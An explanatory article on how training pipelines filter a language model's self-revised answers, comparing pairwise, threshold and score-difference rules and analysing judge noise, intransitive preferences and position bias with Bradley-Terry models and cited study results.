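# Filtering a Model's Self-Revisions: Comparison with the Original or a Fixed Quality Score

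## What a filter on self-revisions does

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rewrite their own answers, and developers can use the rewritten answers as training data. The model answers a prompt, criticises that answer (the original) and writes a new one (the revision). Further training then teaches it to give answers like the revision straight away. This method is cheap because nobody has to write the improved answers by hand. But a revision may be no better than the original, or even worse, and training on it then teaches the model the wrong thing. Some pipelines therefore filter the revisions before training, using a judge to decide which ones to keep. The judge is either a language model prompted to evaluate answers or a reward model, which is trained to output a score for an answer.

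A judge can keep only the revisions it prefers to the originals, or it can keep every revision that reaches a fixed score, regardless of how good the original was. These two rules will often keep the same revisions, but when they don't, the choice of rule determines which ones the model learns to imitate.

### One prompt, from original to training set

The sequence of critique, revision and training comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to make an assistant less harmful without paying people to label harmful answers, and they acknowledged that earlier methods were very similar to this part of theirs. In their running example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's original answer recommends an app. The model then gets a written instruction to identify whatever is harmful in its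 answer, and it writes a critique saying that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. After a second instruction to rewrite the answer, the model produces a revision that advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk.

The researchers then paired the revision with the user's question and left out the original and the critique, so the training example reads as if the model had answered well the first time. A revision has the same format as an original, so they could repeat the loop. They ran it four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 written principles at random to guide the critique and the rewrite.

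The critique is optional. When Bai and colleagues skipped it and asked for the revision directly, small models' revisions were more harmful, but large models did about as well. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) replaces the critique with a check on whether the original answer is correct. The model then rephrases a correct answer or starts over on a wrong one.

Constitutional AI did not filter revisions before supervised training. The paper describes no judging step, and the training data included the revisions from all four rounds, about 731,000 from 182,831 prompts. The principles only guided the rewriting in this stage, although a survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists the method among those that generate answers and then filter them, with adherence to safety principles as the filter. In the later reinforcement learning stage, a model picks the less harmful of two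 answers, but both are new samples from the fine-tuned model, so no judge ever chooses between an original and its revision.

In a filtered pipeline, the judge runs right after the revision step. It reads the prompt and the revision, and under some rules the original too. If it approves the revision, the pipeline adds the prompt and the revision to the training set as a pair.

### Why anyone wants a filter

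Bai and colleagues found that harmlessness scores rose with each round of revision while helpfulness scores fell, so whether the average revision was an improvement depended on which quality was scored. They also found that the critiques were often inaccurate. In one of their samples, about stealing from a grocery store, the fourth critique was that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. The fourth revision therefore omitted the statement that theft is illegal, which probably didn't improve the answer for the person who asked.

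A model may lack the skill to revise its own answers well, and the damage is easier to count when answers are either right or wrong. In *SELF*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had Vicuna, a small chatbot model, refine its own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 16.43% to 15.63%. That is only about ten problems, but two other small models also lost accuracy when they refined without special training. After Vicuna was trained on examples of feedback and refinement written by GPT-4, refining raised its accuracy from 25.39% to 28.28%.

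A net figure like that also doesn't show how many revisions fixed answers and how many broke them. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts revisions by whether the answer was right before and after, and sets a separate reward for each case. Fixing a wrong answer earns a positive reward, and leaving it wrong brings a mild penalty. Revising an answer that was already right is also penalized, and turning a right answer into a wrong one brings the largest penalty. The same cases arise when filtering revisions, but a filter usually has no access to the correct answer.

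Lu and colleagues had their model filter its own refined answers, which cut the training data from about 4,000 answers to 1,800 and raised the share of correct ones from 29.89% to 44.10%. Based on these rounded figures, the filter removed about 1,800 wrong answers and 400 right ones, and more than half of the answers it kept were still wrong. The model trained on the filtered set scored 27.67% on the test, compared with 26.90% without the filter. Lu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the smaller dataset.

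A filter can discard data without raising its average quality if the judge cannot tell good answers from bad. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures a filter by the average quality of the answers after filtering minus the average quality before. The paper studies repeated samples, but the same measure applies to rewrites. When the smallest models tested judged their own mathematics answers, the difference was zero or negative under nearly every method of judging.

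### Four rules for keeping a revision

Let x be the prompt, y₀ the original answer and y₁ the revision. Let s(x, y) be the score a judge gives to a single answer, τ the fixed score, and C(x, y₀, y₁) the answer a judge picks when it reads both.

- The pairwise rule keeps the revision if C(x, y₀, y₁) = y₁.
- The threshold rule keeps it if s(x, y₁) ≥ τ. The original does not appear in the formula.
- The score-difference rule keeps it if s(x, y₁) > s(x, y₀). Equal scores leave the original in place.
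- The combined rule keeps it only if the revision beats the original and also has s(x, y₁) ≥ τ.

In an invented example with scores out of ten and τ = 7, the prompt is "Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain?" The original response explains that air pressure falls with height, so the water's vapour pressure matches it at a lower temperature, and adds that the boiling point drops by roughly one degree Celsius for every 300 metres. It scores 9. The critique calls this too technical, and the revision reads "The air is thinner up there, so water boils sooner." This is true but explains little, and it scores 7. A judge that compares the two responses picks the original, while the threshold rule keeps the revision because its score meets τ.

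Suppose instead that the model first wrote that mountain water boils sooner because it is purer, an answer that scores 2. The revision correctly cites air pressure but adds the false claim that food therefore cooks faster, and it scores 5. A judge that reads both picks the revision. The pairwise and score-difference rules keep the revision despite its error, and the other two rules reject it.

| Rule | Original 9, revision 7 | Original 2, revision 5 | Judge calls per revision |
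|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | rejects | keeps | 1, or 2 with swapped judging |
| Threshold | keeps | rejects | 1 |
| Score-difference | rejects | keeps | 2 |
| Combined | rejects | rejects | 2, or 3 with swapped judging |

Swapped judging asks for the same comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, to guard against judges that favour an answer because of its position. The combined rule's two calls can be one comparison and one score, or two scores used for both tests. The rule can stop early if the first test fails. Under the score-difference rule, a pipeline with several revisions of one original needs to score that original only once.

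If Bai and colleagues had filtered their 731,000 revisions, each against its first answer, the threshold rule would have taken 731,000 judge calls, the score-difference rule about 914,000, and the pairwise rule with swapped judging nearly 1.5 million. Pairwise calls are also longer, because each contains two answers instead of one.

Actual pipelines do not always fit a single rule. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) uses automatic checks to filter rewrites meant to shorten reasoning. A rewrite must contain fewer tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) than its source, which is a relative test, and no more than 12,000 tokens, which is a fixed one, so the pipeline applies the combined rule to length. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for building training data, rewrites only samples that failed its scoring gate, then sends the rewrites back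 through the same gate. Because every original failed, a rewrite that passes is also better than its original by the gate's measure, and no separate comparison is needed.

### Reading together or apart, judging relatively or against a bar

The four rules mix two separate choices, and discussions of them often run the two together. The first choice is whether the judge reads the two versions together or apart. The second is whether the revision has to be better than something else or has to reach a fixed level. The pairwise rule reads together and judges relatively. The threshold rule reads the revision alone and holds it to a fixed level. The score-difference rule reads apart, like the threshold rule, yet its criterion is relative. (A judge could also read both answers side by side, mark each out of ten, and pass the revision at 7, but none of the four rules does this.)

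Papers use "pointwise" for judging one answer at a time, and results about pointwise scoring are often not results about thresholds. For example, Bai and colleagues ran a test on 438 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better. Preference models (reward models trained on human choices) scored each answer separately and got credit when the better one received the higher score. Language models saw both answers and picked one, as in a multiple-choice exam. The test compared scoring answers separately with reading them together, using different models for each, and in both cases success meant identifying the better answer in a pair. It didn't measure how well a cut-off at a fixed score would have worked.

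Song and colleagues changed both how the judge reads answers and the criterion for keeping them. In some of their experiments, the judge scores each answer separately and a threshold does the filtering. In others, the judge compares answers in pairs in a knockout tournament. A difference in results between the two setups could therefore come from either change. They also use two kinds of threshold. A global threshold is one fixed number for all answers. A quantile threshold keeps a top fraction of the scores in a batch, such as the top tenth, so whether an answer is kept depends on the other answers' scores. Only the global kind is a threshold rule in the sense used here.

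### The Bradley-Terry model

A standard piece of mathematics connects comparisons with scores. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every answer has a latent score r, a number nobody observes directly, and that choices between two answers are a noisy reflection of those numbers. If the original has latent score r₀ and the revision r₁, the chance that a judge prefers the revision is

P(revision preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₀))).

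This is the logistic function of the difference r₁ − r₀. A revision that scores the same as the original wins 50% of the time, one that scores one unit higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores three units higher wins 95% of the time. A revision only 0.2 better wins 55% of the time, so a judge that behaved exactly like the model would reject this small but real improvement 45% of the time.

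Reward models are usually based on this formula. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt in which someone has marked the better one. They then train the model to give the better answer the higher score by minimising −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ is the logistic function. Although training uses comparisons, the finished model scores one answer at a time, so its scores can be used as easily in a threshold rule as in a score-difference rule.

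A reward model trained on preference pairs suits the score-difference rule better than the threshold rule. As Lambert puts it, "only differences in scores matter", so adding the same constant to every score changes no preference probability. It doesn't affect the score-difference rule either, but it can change which revisions pass the threshold rule. Adding one point to every score can lift a whole batch of unchanged revisions over τ. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because the two answers in each training pair share a prompt and the loss never compares answers across prompts. The formula gives no meaning to the number τ, so anyone who sets a threshold on such a model needs another way to interpret it.

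If the latent scores were real and the judge could read them without noise, the pairwise and score-difference rules would always agree, since both would test whether r₁ exceeds r₀. With actual judges, they can disagree. A judge that sees both answers may detect that the revision dropped a fact, an omission it would not detect from the revision alone. A judge using a ten-point scale may also give 8 to two answers of different quality. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems about right for filtering too.

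### From the verdict to the training data

The effect of a wrong filtering decision depends on how the developer uses the revision. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the answers in a dataset. Training raises the probability of each word of an answer given the prompt and the words before it, and the loss excludes the prompt itself. Every revision that passes the filter is treated equally as an example to copy, whether it scored 7 or 10. Song and colleagues write the threshold version as maximising the sum of log f(y | x) over the answers, where f(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y for prompt x, and each term is multiplied by 1 if the score reaches τ and by 0 if it doesn't. Lambert notes that a model can recover from some noise in this data if further training stages follow.

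A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, labelled better and worse, and trains the model towards the first and away from the second. Pairing an original with its revision, and labelling the revision as better, assumes that the revision improved on the original, which the threshold rule never checks. In the boiling-water example, the rule would keep the revision that scored 7, and a pair built from it would train the model away from an original that scored 9. For their reinforcement learning baseline, Lu and colleagues simply assumed that the refined answer was better than the original. GPT-4 had written those refinements, so the assumption was more reasonable than it would be for a weak model's revisions of its own answers.

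When the judge rejects a revision, the developer can either put the original into the training set, as Cayir, Tao and colleagues do in *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), or drop the prompt. SELF drops the prompt, which is why its dataset shrank by more than half. SELF can still keep an original, however, because when the model's feedback lists nothing to fix, the original goes to the filter unchanged as its own revision. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* leaves rejected rewrites out of the part of the training that uses rewrites, but keeps the examples they came from in the rest. In one audited run, the checks accepted 2,296 of 3,200 rewrites (71.75%) and rejected 904.

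## Keeping a revision only if it beats the original

Refine-n-Judge, which Cayir and colleagues built at Meta, applies the pairwise rule repeatedly to the same answer, using one language model for every step.

1. The model reads the prompt and the current answer and writes feedback on it, using criteria such as accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance.
2. It rewrites the answer in line with the feedback.
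3. Acting as the judge, it reads both versions, marks each on every criterion, adds up the marks and picks the version with the higher total.
4. If the revision wins, it replaces the current answer and a new round begins.
5. If the revision loses, the pipeline discards it, keeps the current answer and stops. It also stops after ten rounds, even if the revisions are still winning.

The loop compares only the first revision with the original. Each later revision has to beat the latest accepted version. The pipeline varies which version comes first to guard against order bias, but it runs each comparison only once.

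Each round takes three model calls, so a prompt whose first revision wins and whose second loses takes six. Cayir and colleagues ran the loop on about 78,000 prompts from TULU, a public collection of training examples, and most prompts went through only one or two refinements. The original answers came with the dataset, so the model was revising its own answers only after the first round.

### Comparison with refinement alone

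To test what the judge contributes, Cayir and colleagues compared Refine-n-Judge with a pipeline that keeps refining without judging. After one or two rounds, GPT-4 chose Refine-n-Judge's answers over the other pipeline's about 50% of the time. With more rounds, this rose to as much as 72.5%.

The even result at the start is unsurprising because the two pipelines differ only when the judge rejects a revision, and early revisions are usually improvements. In the paper's comparisons, the first revision beat the original 94% of the time. Without a judge, however, the fifth revision beat the second only 33% of the time, and the ninth beat the sixth only 40%. In one example, a one-sentence description of summer grew wordier with each rewrite.

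With the judge in place, the fifth revision beat the second 81% of the time. That figure overstates the method's benefit, because a prompt only has a fifth accepted revision if the judge approved five in a row. It therefore covers only the few prompts where revising kept going well, while the 33% covers prompts in general. The 72.5% is better evidence, since it compares the two pipelines' outputs.

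Much of the judge's value therefore seems to come from stopping the loop. Cayir and colleagues did not test a pipeline with no judge and a fixed limit of two rounds, which might have done nearly as well and cost a third less per round.

Refine-n-Judge's other baselines provide better evidence for revising than for filtering. GPT-4 preferred the final Refine-n-Judge answer to the best of ten fresh answers from the same model 98.4% of the time, and to a single fresh answer 84.8% to 89.0% of the time, depending on the dataset. On a task with checkable answers, finding an acronym for a title, Refine-n-Judge was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a single fresh answer. None of the baselines used a fixed score threshold, so these results can't show whether comparing versions works better than scoring them against a threshold.

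### Training on the surviving answers

Cayir and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama models on TULU, once with its original answers and once with the last accepted answer for each prompt. They tested the models on AlpacaEval and AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | AlpacaEval (% wins) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (% wins) | MT-Bench |
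|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 70.5 | 24.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TULU | 79.3 | 34.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TULU with Refine-n-Judge | 84.8 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 85.1 | 39.4 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | TULU | 88.2 | 51.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | TULU with Refine-n-Judge | 90.5 | 54.3 | 8.6 |

The revised data helped on every test, though less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 19% increase on MT-Bench, which matches the small model's rise from 6.3 without any fine-tuning to 7.5 after training on the revised data. Compared with the same model trained on the original answers, the increase is about 9%.

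Four language models also compared the fine-tuned models' answers. They preferred the model trained on revised data 61.6% to 69.3% of the time for the 8B model and 68.5% to 72.1% for the 70B model. The paper's text mentions a win rate of 80.1%, but the highest figure in its table is 72.1%. Llama 3.3 70B gave the highest rate for both sizes. Cayir and colleagues name the same model as an example of their refiner and judge, so it may have favored answers that fit its own preferences.

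The experiment has no model trained on unfiltered revisions, so the table doesn't show how much of the gains came from filtering and how much from revising.

### Selective Reflection-Tuning

Two older papers include training runs with and without selection. *Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rewrite two public training sets, Alpaca and WizardLM, and trained a small Llama 2 model on all the rewrites. *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added a filter. ChatGPT is the teacher and the Llama model is the student, so these are not self-revisions, but the filter still chooses between an old version and a new one.

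No judge reads the two versions. The student computes a statistic for each, and the pipeline keeps the version with the better value, which makes this a score-difference rule with an unusual score. For rewritten answers, the score is the reversed instruction-following difficulty, or r-IFD:

r-IFD = ppl(x | y′) / ppl(x)

Here x is the instruction, and y′ is the answer placed inside a request to guess which instruction it responds to. Perplexity, written ppl, measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and is lower when the model assigns each word a higher probability. An r-IFD of 0.5 means that including the answer halves the student's perplexity on the instruction. The filter keeps the answer with the lower r-IFD, on the theory that an answer teaches more if the student can infer the instruction from it.

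Two examples from the paper show that r-IFD measures how much an answer reveals about the question, not whether the answer is correct. The instruction "Reverse a linked list", answered with working code, gets 0.148, which is good. An instruction to identify the type of the sentence "I drove to the store yesterday", answered correctly with "Declarative sentence", gets 0.921, which is bad, because the answer reveals little about the question. An answer that repeated the question would probably score well.

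The pipeline rewrites instructions first, then answers. For instructions, the student uses the unreversed score, ppl(y | x) / ppl(y), and keeps the version with the higher value, which leaves the answer harder to predict. After both stages, Li and colleagues dropped every example that still had its old answer.

| Rewritten dataset | Selection | Examples | AlpacaEval (% wins) | Average on four other benchmarks |
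|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | No | 52,002 | 76.99 | 56.18 |
| Alpaca | Yes | 37,114 | 79.58 | 56.05 |
| WizardLM | No | 70,000 | 78.88 | 56.21 |
| WizardLM | Yes | 46,325 | 83.48 | 56.79 |

Selection raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 2.6 points on Alpaca and 4.6 on WizardLM. Each win rate has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the Alpaca gain is about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference and could easily be due to chance, while the WizardLM gain is about 2.4 times. Scores on the other benchmarks, which test knowledge, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions, barely changed.

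The runs also differed in ways other than which version of each answer they used. The filtered sets were about 30% smaller, but this probably worked against them, since the win rate fell to 74.29% when Li and colleagues trained on only 926 of the selected WizardLM examples. More seriously, the filter removed whole prompts, so the gain could come entirely from dropping prompts that ChatGPT handled badly rather than from choosing the better of two answers. The filtered WizardLM model also wrote answers about 6% longer, and language model judges tend to favour longer answers.

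Li and colleagues also compared the models using GPT-4 as the judge. On 1,030 prompts, the model with selection beat the one without by 329 to 267, with 434 ties. The model with selection also won by 401 to 213 against a model trained on a random choice between each original and its rewrite. Random choice did worse than using every rewrite, so a filter that doesn't separate good rewrites from bad ones can be worse than no filter.

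On a smaller set of 218 prompts, the full method beat selection by r-IFD alone by 74 to 48, but it beat selection by the unreversed score alone by only 58 to 53. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from choosing between instructions. Since r-IFD is the score that filters revised answers, the paper is weaker evidence for that kind of filtering than its headline results suggest.

### Guessing at the stopping point

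A judge that compares versions needs a visible difference between them, and the differences shrink as a refinement loop continues. Cayir and colleagues measured this effect by having their judge repeat each comparison ten times with the order shuffled. The judge picked the first revision over the original every time. Its agreement with its earlier verdicts fell from 100% to 80% within the first four refinements. When it compared the last accepted answer with the revision it had rejected, agreement was close to 50%.

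These figures measure the judge's consistency, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. The 50% still matters because an inconsistent judge can't be reliably right. The loop is supposed to stop when the answer stops improving, but in practice it stops when a nearly random judgment goes against the revision, so the number of rounds a prompt gets is partly luck.

Revision also becomes riskier the better the original answer is. In *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to revise answers and scored the answers with a reward model before and after revision. Weak answers generally improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse.

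They taught the reviser when to leave an answer alone by labeling training examples according to the revision's score minus the original's. Examples with a gain above 1.0 got the label for a major revision, and those with a gain below 0.3 usually got the label for no revision. This moves the score-difference rule from the filter into the reviser. It helped, but when the improved reviser changed the best-ranked answers in the test set, only 55.7% of those answers got better. A loop that has worked for several rounds is revising answers of this kind, so nearly half its changes may not be improvements.

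### How errors accumulate over rounds

Suppose an answer has reached the point where each new revision is exactly as good as the last, and the judge accepts each one with probability p. The chance of exactly k acceptances before the first rejection is pᵏ(1 − p), and the expected number, ignoring the cap on rounds, is

p / (1 − p).

At p = 0.5, the loop makes one empty acceptance on average before it stops, and at p = 0.75 it makes three. A cap of ten rounds barely changes these averages, which become 1.0 and 2.8. The cap has a large effect only when the judge is very lenient. At p = 0.9, it cuts the average from 9 to 5.9.

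Refine-n-Judge appears to be near p = 0.5 at its stopping point. The true value for late revisions is probably somewhat higher, because Cayir and colleagues measured it on revisions that the judge had already rejected once. One empty acceptance is a small error, but most of their prompts went through only one or two refinements, so it could be a fair share of a prompt's total. An empty acceptance doesn't lower the answer's quality, but it uses three more calls and moves the wording further from the original for no benefit.

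Revisions that make the answer worse are a bigger concern, and the Bradley-Terry model gives an idea of the damage. If every revision is worse than the current answer by d on the latent scale, the odds of acceptance, p / (1 − p), equal e⁻ᵈ. That is also the expected number of bad revisions the judge lets through. Each one costs d, so the expected total loss is

d · e⁻ᵈ.

This peaks at 0.37, when d = 1, because much worse revisions are rarely accepted and slightly worse ones do little harm. Without a judge, ten rounds at d = 1 would lose 10 points. Even a noisy judge therefore protects well against bad revisions, provided its errors are random.

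Suppose instead that the judge is systematically biased and gives every revision a bonus b, perhaps because revisions tend to be longer. The expected loss becomes d · eᵇ⁻ᵈ. With b = 2 and d = 1, the judge accepts 2.7 bad revisions on average and the answer loses 2.7 points, more than seven times the loss without the bonus. The bias favors the revision in every round, and each accepted revision becomes the standard for the next. Refine-n-Judge may be less prone to length bias than most pipelines because its criteria include conciseness. When Cayir and colleagues gave it deliberately wordy answers, it cut their length by 52%.

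Stopping at the first rejection can also cut off further improvements. If every revision is better by 0.2 points, and so passes 55% of the time, the loop accepts only 1.2 revisions on average before a wrong rejection ends it. The expected gain is about 0.24 points, compared with 2 points for ten rounds without a judge. So the loop suits a model that makes a few large improvements, but it loses most of the possible gain from one that makes many small ones. A developer could let the model try again after a rejection, but that also gives bad revisions more chances to pass by luck.

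Cayir and colleagues suggest having several judges vote on whether to keep a revision. With three independent judges, a revision that is one point worse than the original passes 18% of the time, compared with 27% for a single judge. Voting doesn't help when the revision and the original are equally good, because the majority verdict is then as random as a single judge's. It also doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) combine judges by giving more weight to those whose verdicts are consistent with one another. This method agreed with human rankings better than a plain average did. They acknowledge that if most of the judges consistently prefer longer answers, the combined verdict may too.

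### Preferences that run in a circle

Even if the judge made no random errors and each revision beat the one before it, the last version might not beat the first. That is guaranteed only if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers B to A and C to B, it also prefers C to A. If it prefers A to C instead, its preferences are intransitive and the three answers form a cycle.

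Cycles can arise when a judge weighs several criteria. In this invented example, the judge picks whichever version is better on two of three criteria.

| Version | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Worst | Middle | Best |
| First revision | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Second revision | Best | Worst | Middle |

The first revision beats the original on accuracy and clarity. The second revision beats the first on accuracy and conciseness. But the original beats the second revision on clarity and conciseness. A loop that compares each revision only with the version just before it accepts both revisions and ends with an answer that the same judge ranks below the original.

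Comparisons can't form a cycle like this when each answer has a single fixed score. If the second revision scores higher than the first, and the first scores higher than the original, the second must score higher than the original. The score-difference rule therefore avoids cycles as long as the pipeline scores each version once and reuses the score. A relative test on a measured quantity such as length avoids them too. The judge in Refine-n-Judge also adds up points for each answer, but it scores both answers again in every comparison, and an answer's score may depend on the answer it is compared with.

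Real judges produce cycles in a minority of cases, but not rarely. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare three chatbots' answers to the same prompts, two at a time and in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of the triples were intransitive, depending on the chatbots. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 20.9% to 22.9%. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

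Newer judges vary as well. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found violations in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports lower averages for four judges, with between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples cyclic, but the cycles were concentrated in certain documents. Between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle, and in the worst document 30.4% of triples were cyclic.

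Qian and colleagues report a much higher rate, an average of 0.44 for eight small open models that judged which reply in a dialogue was more engaging. This probably isn't comparable with the other figures, because each dialogue had six candidate replies, and six items can't form cycles in more than 40% of their triples if every pair has one winner. The measure may also have counted pairs whose winner changed with the order of the replies.

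Order bias causes some of the cycles. For GPT-4-Turbo, Xu and colleagues found that averaging over both orders reduced them by 17% to 44% compared with one random order. Some cycles remained even among prompts where order never changed the winner, and they attribute these to the judge's shifting criteria. Asking the judge to reason step by step, a common way to improve its verdicts, made intransitivity more frequent in their tests. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found that this reasoning increased intransitivity, although it made the judge more accurate.

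Some of this could still be noise around a single underlying ranking, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested that assumption on choices such as moral dilemmas and rejected it for every model and dataset. Judging answers is a different task, but the result gives reason to doubt that more samples from the same judge will remove the cycles.

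With GPT-4-Turbo, Xu and colleagues found that cycles were most frequent, at 8.5%, when all three chatbots were of similar quality. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* links cycles to outputs that differ only subtly. These findings are the most relevant to a refinement loop because successive revisions of one answer also differ only subtly, especially towards the end of the chain.

The loop also selects for cycles. Suppose a fraction c of triples are cyclic, and revisions have stopped improving, so the order in which the versions appeared has nothing to do with their quality. Three answers without a cycle can be ranked in six ways, and only one of these gives two acceptances in a row. A cycle can run in two directions, and one of those does. Among chains with two acceptances, the share in which the original would beat the second revision is therefore

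3c / (1 + 2c).

A cycle rate of 4.0% becomes 11%, and a rate of 8.5% becomes 22%. Real improvement lowers these numbers, since a large gain in the first round is hard to undo. In Cayir and colleagues' comparisons, the fourth and fifth accepted revisions always beat the original, though again only for prompts whose chains got that far. The risk is greatest when the original was already good.

The remedy is to compare the last version with the original before adding it to the training set. This takes one extra call per prompt, or two if the pair is judged in both orders, and only prompts with at least two accepted revisions need it. It catches cycles and some of the slow drift that comparisons between neighbouring versions miss. It doesn't catch a bias towards revisions, because the same bias affects the final comparison.

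A fuller check would compare every pair of versions and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results. Xu and colleagues did this with whole chatbots instead of single answers, and their ranking agreed slightly better with human preferences than one based on a fixed opponent. A chain of five versions needs ten comparisons, which is a lot for one training example. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* also found that repairing rankings afterward helped little, and that using cycles to identify documents where the judge is unreliable helped more. A filter can likewise treat a failed final comparison as a sign that the judge is unreliable on that prompt, and either return to the original or drop the prompt.

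## How the order of presentation biases the comparison

When a judge compares two versions, its verdict can be changed by order bias, a tendency to favour the first answer or the second regardless of content. Researchers who rank chatbots can spread this bias over both chatbots, because neither naturally comes first. An original naturally comes before its revision, so anyone who writes a filter prompt is likely to present them in that order, and the bias then favours the same side every time. A judge that favours the second answer will accept too many revisions across the dataset, and one that favours the first will reject too many.

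If a filter always shows the two answers in the same order, its verdicts alone can't reveal position bias. When the revision is always shown second and wins 80% of the time, the revisions may be better than the originals, or the judge may favour whichever answer comes second. Collecting more verdicts in the same order won't distinguish between these explanations. The score-difference rule avoids this bias because the judge never sees both answers at once, though the order of the options in a scoring rubric can have its own effects.

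### Adding position to the Bradley-Terry model

The model needs one more term. Let d = r₁ − r₀ be the difference in latent score between the revision and the original, and let b be the advantage the judge gives to whichever answer comes first. The chance that the revision wins is then

- 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b))) when the revision comes first
- 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b))) when it comes second.

For a judge that favours the second answer, b is negative. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *DIAL*, with a separate b for each judge. They trace the term to statistical work from 1977.

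Suppose b = 1 and the two answers are equally good, so d = 0. The revision then wins 73% of the time in the favoured position and 27% in the other. Keeping the order fixed therefore has the same effect as raising or lowering every revision's quality by one point.

If the two verdicts in swapped judging are independent, the revision wins both in 20% of cases and loses both in another 20%. The verdicts conflict in the remaining 61% (the figures are rounded). An unbiased judge would also give conflicting verdicts on half of such pairs, because it chooses at random between equally good answers. A high conflict rate alone therefore does not establish order bias.

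Now suppose the revision is one point better. It wins 88% of the time in the favoured position and 50% in the other, so it wins in both orders only 44% of the time. An unbiased judge would accept it 73% of the time in a single comparison. Most of the difference comes from requiring two wins, which would lower the unbiased judge's acceptance rate to 53%. The bias accounts for the remaining drop to 44%.

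Order matters most when the answers are close in quality. With b = 1, switching the revision's position changes its chance of winning by 46 percentage points when d = 0, but by only 10 when d = 3. Late in a refinement loop, most revisions are close in quality to the current answer. If a fixed order favours the revision, it works like the constant bonus described earlier. When every revision is one point worse than the current answer, a loop with b = 1 loses an average of 1 point before it stops, compared with 0.37 for a loop with an unbiased judge.

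### Telling bias from random flips

Language models usually sample their output, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same two answers in the same order. When the verdict changes after the order is swapped, the cause is sometimes this randomness.

Repeating a comparison in the same order measures how often the judge's verdicts conflict by chance. Let p₁ be the revision's chance of winning when it comes first and p₂ its chance when it comes second. The conflict rate between swapped orders exceeds the average conflict rate between repeats by (p₁ − p₂)². In the example with equally good answers, repeats conflict 39% of the time and swapped orders 61%. For a judge without order bias, the two rates are the same.

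Cayir and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so the agreement of about 50% near the end of their loop could come from a judge picking at random, always picking the first answer, or a mix of the two.

The direction of the conflicts is a second clue. A judge can contradict itself by choosing the first answer both times or by choosing the second answer both times. Under the model, the first kind of conflict is e²ᵇ times as common as the second, whatever the quality of the answers, so

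b = ½ ln(first-place conflicts / second-place conflicts).

Random flips alone would divide the conflicts evenly. This check also works when developers run the judge at temperature 0, which makes a model output its most likely answer. Repeating a comparison in the same order then reveals very little, because the judge nearly always gives the same answer.

### How large the bias is

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave three LLM judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Llama3-8B changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. The judges could declare a tie, and these figures include changes from a winner to a tie.

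Chance can't explain the highest figure, because a judge that ignored order and made each choice among the three outcomes independently would be inconsistent on at most 67% of pairs. The other two rates could in principle be noise, but for Qwen3-4B, indirect evidence suggests that the inconsistencies mostly aren't. Feng and colleagues ran their test of 650 questions, with 15 pairs each, ten times on this judge, and its average inconsistency had a variance of only 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. If the inconsistent pairs had been random in each run, the variance would have been several times larger. Most of the conflicts therefore seem to recur on the same pairs, which means that order changes the verdict there.

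The harder half of the test resembles a self-revision filter, because all the answers to a question come from one model. Judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on these answers as on answers from models of very different ability. Even Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, the best of the thirteen general-purpose models tested, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People were no more consistent, with an inconsistency rate of 33% on complex tasks.

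These rates don't show which position a judge favours. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated this for three judges, using 1,000 pairs of news summaries, each judged in both orders at temperature 0. The paper's position parameter is half of b, so the table doubles it. The count-based estimates come from applying the formula above to the paper's conflict counts.

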